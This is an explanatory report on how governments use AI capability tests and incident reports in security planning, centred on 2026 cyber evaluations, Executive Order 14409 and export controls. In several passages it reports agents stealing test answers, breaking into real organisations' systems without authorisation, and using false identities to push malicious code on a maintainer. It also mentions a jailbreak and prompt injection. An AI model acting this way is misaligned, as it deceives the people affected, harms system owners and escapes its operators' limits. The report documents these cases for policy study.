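# How governments use AI incident and capability reports in security planning

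## The reports governments receive and the bodies that plan with them

Governments plan for the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI) partly by using reports on what AI systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. These reports come from government testers, AI companies, outside researchers, intelligence agencies and foreign governments. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the US company Anthropic, was better at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before. The finding reached the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, they published an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warning the country's business leaders and asking them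 to tighten their defences.

At about the same time, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the AISI result. Officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and other bodies also planned to meet about what the model meant for the financial sector, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

Summaries of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) findings on Claude Mythos Preview differed in how large an advance they described. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Kendall and Jarvis called the model "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than its predecessors, which fits the second result better. Ofcom called it "incrementally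 more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, which fits the first better. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's "cyber range" in full, and added only later, as City AM reported, that this range simulated a corporate network. A planner who reads only a summary could easily prepare for the wrong threat.

### Kinds of report and kinds of risk

AISI's evaluation of Mythos is a capability report, a document on what an AI model can do, usually based on tests by its developer, a government or an outside evaluator. It gives evidence about the model's ability under test conditions, not about whether anyone has used that ability or will.

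An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its operator had not authorised. Many of the 2026 cases involve agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its experimental agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and taken the answers to a test from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

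A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Anthropic attributed its three cases to misconfigured test environments that let the models reach the internet. If an engineer had noticed the open connection before any model used it, the misconfiguration would have been a near miss.

Real cases are harder to classify. In AISI's own tests that July, agents took unauthorised actions against real websites and people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this rate doesn't show how often products on sale misbehave. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused and investigators found no harm, so someone who counts only harm would call this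 a near miss.

US agencies count incidents differently. In October 2026 they defined a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set. They defined a near miss as an event that fell short of that but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both definitions. The approach to the maintainer looks like an incident under the first definition, because the agent had already left its task. A country's incident count can therefore depend on the definition it uses, even when AI systems behave the same way.

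Planners also sort reports by type of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In August 2026, for example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to scout Siemens industrial controllers and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm nobody intended, including by acting outside its instructions. It covers the agent that pestered the maintainer as well as more ordinary failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written by two staff members at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists false outputs and breakdowns in critical infrastructure among its examples. It has a separate category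 for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data.

Misuse and accidents call for different investigators. Police and intelligence officers look for a person after misuse, while most of the evidence about an accident is in the logs of whoever was running the model. But the cause is seldom obvious on the first day, so officials may have to respond before they know which kind of event they are dealing with. For example, an outsider can plant hidden instructions in text that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The US agencies treat whatever the agent then does as instructed, so such an event falls outside their definition of a control incident.

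Capability reports are relevant both to criminals' use of AI and to AI agents that act without instruction. The ministers' April letter was about criminals with better tools. By August, AISI and two AI companies had reported agents using hacking skills in ways nobody had told them to.

### What planners do with a report

A report can lead officials to warn the people at risk, rank the danger against others, harden defences, restrict a model or prepare an emergency response. Each of these actions requires different evidence.

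For a warning, speed matters more than certainty. In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government's basic security certificate and sign up for free attack alerts. Officials already recommended all three steps against ordinary hackers, so a firm that followed the advice would have lost very little if AISI had overrated Mythos. The letter needed little technical detail because its readers only had to know that the threat had grown and what to do about it. But after a mistaken warning, recipients take the next one less seriously.

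Ranking risks takes longer. Officials who compile a national risk register compare AI with floods, pandemics and other dangers by likelihood and impact, and a capability test measures neither directly. It can show that a model is capable of an attack, but the assessors still have to judge how many people would try it and how much damage would follow. They can wait months for better evidence, but the evidence goes out of date while they wait. According to Kendall and Jarvis, AISI estimated in April 2026 that the capabilities of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of their time) were doubling every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. Capabilities would grow eightfold in a year at the newer rate and slightly less than threefold at the older one, so an assessor who ranked the risk once a year using the older figure would be badly underestimating capabilities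 by the end of the year.

How much detail officials need in a report depends on what they want to harden. A trend can justify general spending. A week after the ministers' letter, the government promised a further £90 million to help defend small and medium-sized businesses and invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. Better basic security also protects against human attackers, so the case for the money did not depend on one test. An engineer protecting a particular plant needs much more detail, including which device is affected, what its weakness is and what the signs of an attack are. The August warning about Siemens controllers was this kind of report. Defenders can also learn from capability reports which tools they could use themselves. Two UK pilot schemes have used frontier AI to find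 and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Governments need the strongest evidence when they restrict a model. A restriction costs the developer money and takes a tool away from everyone who uses it lawfully, so officials should expect a challenge. They need to know which version of the model the evidence concerns and which safeguards (filters and similar measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) were running during the test. They also need to know whether an attacker could get the same help from another model. Officials have to act quickly, because a restriction does the most good before release, and no authority can recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own machines. They also need the legal power to impose a restriction. The UK government did not have to look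 for one with Mythos, because Anthropic had itself held the model back from general release. The US Commerce Department used its export control powers in June 2026.

Emergency planning needs different evidence before and during an incident. An official writing a scenario in advance wants a severe but plausible story with plenty of detail, and doesn't need proof that it will happen. During an incident, responders need to know within hours which systems an agent has reached, whether it is still running and whom to call at the company. Narayan announced in October 2026 that the UK would work out how to contain incidents involving agents and support those affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026).

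The reports of 2026 mostly came too late for that purpose. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government health portal. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its author is an executive at a security vendor and has a commercial interest in the problem, but the delays are long by any standard. Planners can still use a report that arrives after twelve weeks to improve the next scenario.

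Faster reporting would not solve this alone. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for the leading AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting, a one-way notice to an authority after the event, from incident response, the joint work of containing an incident in real time. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cautions governments against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond, and against setting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. FMF's members would have to meet those deadlines, so the second caution is partly self-interested. A short first notice followed by a fuller account some weeks later would largely address that concern.

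### The receiving bodies and their powers

In the UK, reports now go through few steps to reach the top of government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in the science and technology department. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, transfers responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, and puts a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister in charge of overall strategy. In September the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and handles serious attacks.

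None of these bodies can make AI developers hand over test results. Narayan's October 2026 plans included examining how the government could learn of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

The main US testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. In March 2026, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood pointed out in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that no statute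 authorised the centre. They wanted Congress to pass one so that a later administration could not easily divert it. They write for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to President Trump, so the concern is not limited to his opponents.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI receives. Former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring it influence and perhaps money. Both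 could be right. Now that the centre has stopped publishing, its findings can still shape federal decisions, but hospitals and water companies can't use them.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

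| Body | Part in planning | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| **UK:** AISI | Tests frontier models | Advises only |
| NCSC | Issues guidance and alerts, handles serious cyber attacks | Advises only |
| Cabinet Office | Coordinates ministries, AI strategy and emergency planning | No power specific to AI |
| **US:** CAISSI | Tests models by agreement, writes guidance | Advises only |
| NSA | Gathers foreign intelligence, protects national security systems | Advises only |
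| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure | Receives some mandatory cyber incident reports; cannot restrict a model |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy | Advises only |
| **EU:** AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can compel disclosure; the European Commission can restrict a model |
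| **China:** Cyberspace Administration | Regulates online services, including public AI services | Can compel disclosure and suspend a service |
| Emergency management system | Plans for and directs the response to disasters | Broad emergency powers, none specific to AI models |

No US body in the table can restrict a model on its own authority. A different part of the Commerce Department handles export controls, and Executive Order 14409 provides for pre-release testing only with companies' consent.

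The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has much more formal power. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026. China's Cyberspace Administration requires a security assessment before a company opens a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. That rule grew out of controls on online content, so the filings may not contain the information an emergency planner would want.

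### How the arrangements took shape, 2023 to 2025

For a time, the United States required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Biden imposed the requirement by executive order in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The same order led to the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the reporting requirement, but the institute survived.

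The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, also dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name. His department told the renamed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These mainly concern misuse rather than accidents.

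The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to build AI into existing incident response, to minimize the damage a system failure could do to critical services. It assigned NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on standards and on equipment for response teams. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the plan as a blueprint but found gaps in its authorities and implementation. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended regular exercises with companies, and a plan to make information sharing compulsory if voluntary sharing proved inadequate.

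NIST held its first workshop on the subject in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. Some warned that automated attacks and agent failures might happen too fast for human responders to react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency now plans to revise its standard guide to cyber incidents and may add a separate part on misuse and malfunction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices in October for agents that act outside their instructions, and that NIST presented these as progress on the Action Plan's request. By then, fifteen months after the plan, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases of agents doing this.

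## Government tests of what AI models can do

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so governments also test new models to find out what harm people could do with them. The tests they have described in most detail are about hacking. AISI has run such tests since 2023.

### How a cyber evaluation works

AISI and CAISI cannot demand access to a model, so they rely on its developer to grant it. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having made earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI also receives major US models before release, ITPro reported in October. The testers may have only a few days. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according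 to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month.

Next, the testers and the developer decide whether the model's safeguards will be on. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with them switched off. A model with its safeguards on might refuse the task, and its score would then reflect the refusal more than its hacking ability.

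Testers also need a target for the model to attack. A capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests one skill, such as breaking into a website. A cyber range is a simulated network where an attacker has to link dozens of steps across several machines. AISI began by adapting public puzzles, then moved to building its own ranges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, and they poorly represented the monitoring a real defender would have. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already having a foothold in the network, so they don't test whether a model could get in from outside.

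Testers then give the model a goal, software tools and a budget. They measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and its size strongly affects the result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, mostly with budgets between ten and a thousand times the usual size. Scores rose substantially on several sets, including the cybersecurity ones, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets. A test with a small budget may therefore miss much of a new model's improvement over older ones.

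Testers repeat each task because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI typically makes five attempts at a puzzle and ten at a range. It scores a puzzle as solved or unsolved. On a range, it counts the steps completed as well as the full successes, to measure the progress of models that never reach the end. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds in three of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Even a 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker, because ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, provided no defender noticed the failures.

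Finally, the testers compare the model with earlier ones. Old tests become less useful for this as new models solve nearly everything in them. AISI therefore also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The estimates are least reliable for the best models, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

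The ministers' letter of April 2026 shortened the doubling time from 4.7 months to four and applied it to frontier models' capabilities in general, although AISI had measured only self-contained hacking tasks. The horizon would grow eightfold in a year at the letter's rate but roughly sixfold at the measured one, so a planner who relied on the letter would have overestimated the measured trend. But Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored well above that trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether a faster one had begun.

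Testers look for the most a model can do because they are planning for people who will try to do the same. Safeguards on a commercial product stop many of those people, but some will find ways around them. Safeguards offer much less protection in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, cited AISI's reporting in putting open-weight models four to six months behind the best models. A test without safeguards therefore gives planners a few months' notice of what may become freely available. McFadyen and colleagues add that tests with large budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, while tests with small budgets show what attackers with less money could do.

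Even this kind of test shows only the minimum a model can do, since better tools or human guidance might get more out of it. It also shows little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. AISI later explained that the July 2026 runs in which agents acted against real websites had a different purpose, to compare two cyber ranges.

### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on puzzles at four levels of difficulty and on attacks against two cyber ranges. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed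 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos could not finish the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Mythos's scores on The Last Ones were also still rising when it reached the token limit.

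The most important limits of the tests were that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* similarly warns that such models may not defend real systems as well as their high benchmark scores suggest.

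AISI had also tested an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through the model's development. Anthropic gave its first outside users a stronger version on 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In AISI's tests, the stronger version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI published those results in May, so the official warnings of April were based on a weaker version than the one already in use.

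### The official responses in April 2026

On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks, whom they had summoned to the Treasury at short notice. The officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs.

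The evidence Bloomberg describes came from the developer. Anthropic had said that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and it had discussed the model with US officials before the launch. None of its published examples involved a bank's own systems, though one involved a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. AISI had not yet published its evaluation. A company's account of its own product is weak evidence for most purposes, but it was enough for a private warning that committed the banks to very little.

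The British ministers' letter of 15 April relied mainly on AISI, which was the source of its claims about Mythos's abilities and the doubling time. Kendall and Jarvis also drew on company announcements, mentioning OpenAI's expansion of its own programme of controlled access to cyber tools as a sign that the change did not come from Anthropic alone.

Ofcom's letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), followed on 21 April. It cited AISI's evaluation and the ministers' letter, and tied both to the existing duties of operators of essential services. Black expected operators to assess the risks from frontier models and take measures in line with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a standard for judging an organisation's defences, and said Ofcom would contact them to review their progress. A regulated company could hardly ignore this, whereas a business that received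 only the ministers' letter was free to do nothing. Neither letter mentioned that AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

### How far Mythos changed the threat

Some security researchers thought the alarm was excessive. Bruce Schneier, a writer on security technology, cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. He noted that earlier AI tools had prompted similar warnings. He still wanted organisations to reassess their defences, because hacking capabilities had been spreading steadily.

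Research at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, supports Schneier on that last point. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused hacking puzzles from an earlier study with human participants. People had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. Claude Code, an agent anyone could buy access to, solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Products already on sale therefore posed much of the danger that officials associated with Mythos.

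Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, told The Record that AISI's report had brought "rigorous realism to the frenzy". He thought it showed that AI hacking skills were improving even faster than people had believed, and also that the test had limits. He compared Mythos to a football striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper.

In a more detailed reply in June, the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (writing code to take advantage of a known flaw), with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered selected companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos, so heavier searching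 could explain much of the rise. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, used Mythos, it found one minor flaw.

Mythos's lead in exploit writing was therefore more than hype. But Schneier's caution about the immediate threat was reasonable, because a benchmark lead is weak evidence of how soon criminals would benefit, and in April most of them could not use the model at all.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The goal was to take control of the research systems, and AISI did not deliberately build in a way to reach it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, with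 a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

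Zero Energy had some of the defences missing from the earlier ranges but no human security team. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers without having to break through to them. Because of these limitations, Haigh said the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

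### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a US process for reviewing models before release.

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no firm right to learn its own model's results.

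Access under Section 3(b) is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered model. If it does, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

The 30 days come before release to those other partners. Many press accounts say they come before public release, which Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* identifies as a misreading. The order does not limit how long a model may stay with the partners, so the government and a developer could in principle keep it from everyone else indefinitely. This stage may be the most useful part of the scheme for security planners, because defenders could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same model. Under section 2(c), CISA is to help operators of critical infrastructure,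 such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain covered models where appropriate.

Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as a licensing scheme. The order gives officials no power to block a model, so when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models later that month, it used export controls instead.

Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. Its staff are to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real and decide which patches should go out first. Companies take part voluntarily. Coordination matters more now that AI models find flaws in bulk, because several teams may otherwise scan the same software and flood its maintainers with duplicate reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury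 had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that gathering sensitive information about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model would not become a covered model because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it often ignored its operator's limits. Officials have reason to worry about both. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI's voluntary agreements allow tests for other national security risks, but the order attaches no consequences to those tests.

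### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin to use them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details.

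Neither the government nor the developers have to publish a review or even acknowledge that one took place, CBS News reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Another group, Protect Democracy, requested the records and sued (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

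A hospital or a state emergency office therefore can't find out from the government whether a new model has passed the threshold, or what passing it would mean. British organisations had AISI's account of Zero Energy about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Semafor's commentary defends the secrecy. It argues that the framework exists mainly to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also argues that the science of testing is too young for officials to certify any model as safe, so they have little to publish. This is a better argument for withholding test results than for withholding the rules. A developer needs to know roughly what will bring its model under review, and the government can explain this without revealing what the NSA has learned about any model.

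De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods classified, as export control rules have done for decades. Those rules stated the length of encryption key that brought a product under control, so companies could check whether their products were covered. A threshold for hacking ability is harder to state because a model's score depends on its token budget and tools, so the threshold would also have to specify the test conditions. De Mooy also suggests a simple public screen, based for example on computing power, which avoids that problem. It would tell developers when to expect a review without determining the outcome.

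### Civilian or intelligence testers

The order puts the NSA in charge of the decision and gives NIST, the parent body of CAISI, only a consulting role. One argument for this is that the NSA tracks foreign hackers and can use what it learns to test a model against methods that a public benchmark would leave out. It also has the secure facilities and cleared staff to handle both that knowledge and an unreleased model. Secrecy also protects the test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the arrangement but accepts that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers would also find it harder to train a model to pass a test they had never seen.

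Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside can check the work. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Security staff at the private companies that run critical infrastructure may never learn the results. The Zero Energy test shows how outside checking helps. AISI's review missed the router error, but AISI published the error along with the results, so readers could allow for it. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could lead the NSA to designate the wrong models, and no one outside would be able to notice.

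A voluntary scheme also depends on developers' trust. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises companies on the order, pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold. Developers outside the United States may face objections at home if they hand a model to the NSA, an American signals intelligence agency. The NSA gathers intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so any company might doubt that it would report every flaw a model uncovered. If a major developer does not take part, the government learns nothing about that company's models from the scheme.

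A civilian tester would not necessarily be more open. The Congressional Research Service observed that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether. Secret work can also happen outside an intelligence agency. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force it convenes.

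In Britain, the civilian AISI runs the tests and publishes much of what it finds. The NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, helped review the design of Zero Energy and wrote the advice that accompanied the results. This arrangement gives AISI some access to classified expertise while keeping part of the process public, but it still depends on developers' willingness to share their models. A US version would need a civilian centre strong enough to work with the NSA as an equal. In November 2026 the existing US centre had a small budget and no permanent leader.

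## An outside report of failed safeguards and the June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. No government had taken stronger action against a model already on the market. The US action followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

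### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders early access to its best hacking model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

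Amazon's researchers then got past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, which reached senior officials partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials there encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

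The NSA had already been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China.

Anthropic says an official called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

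### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because officials could identify its users.

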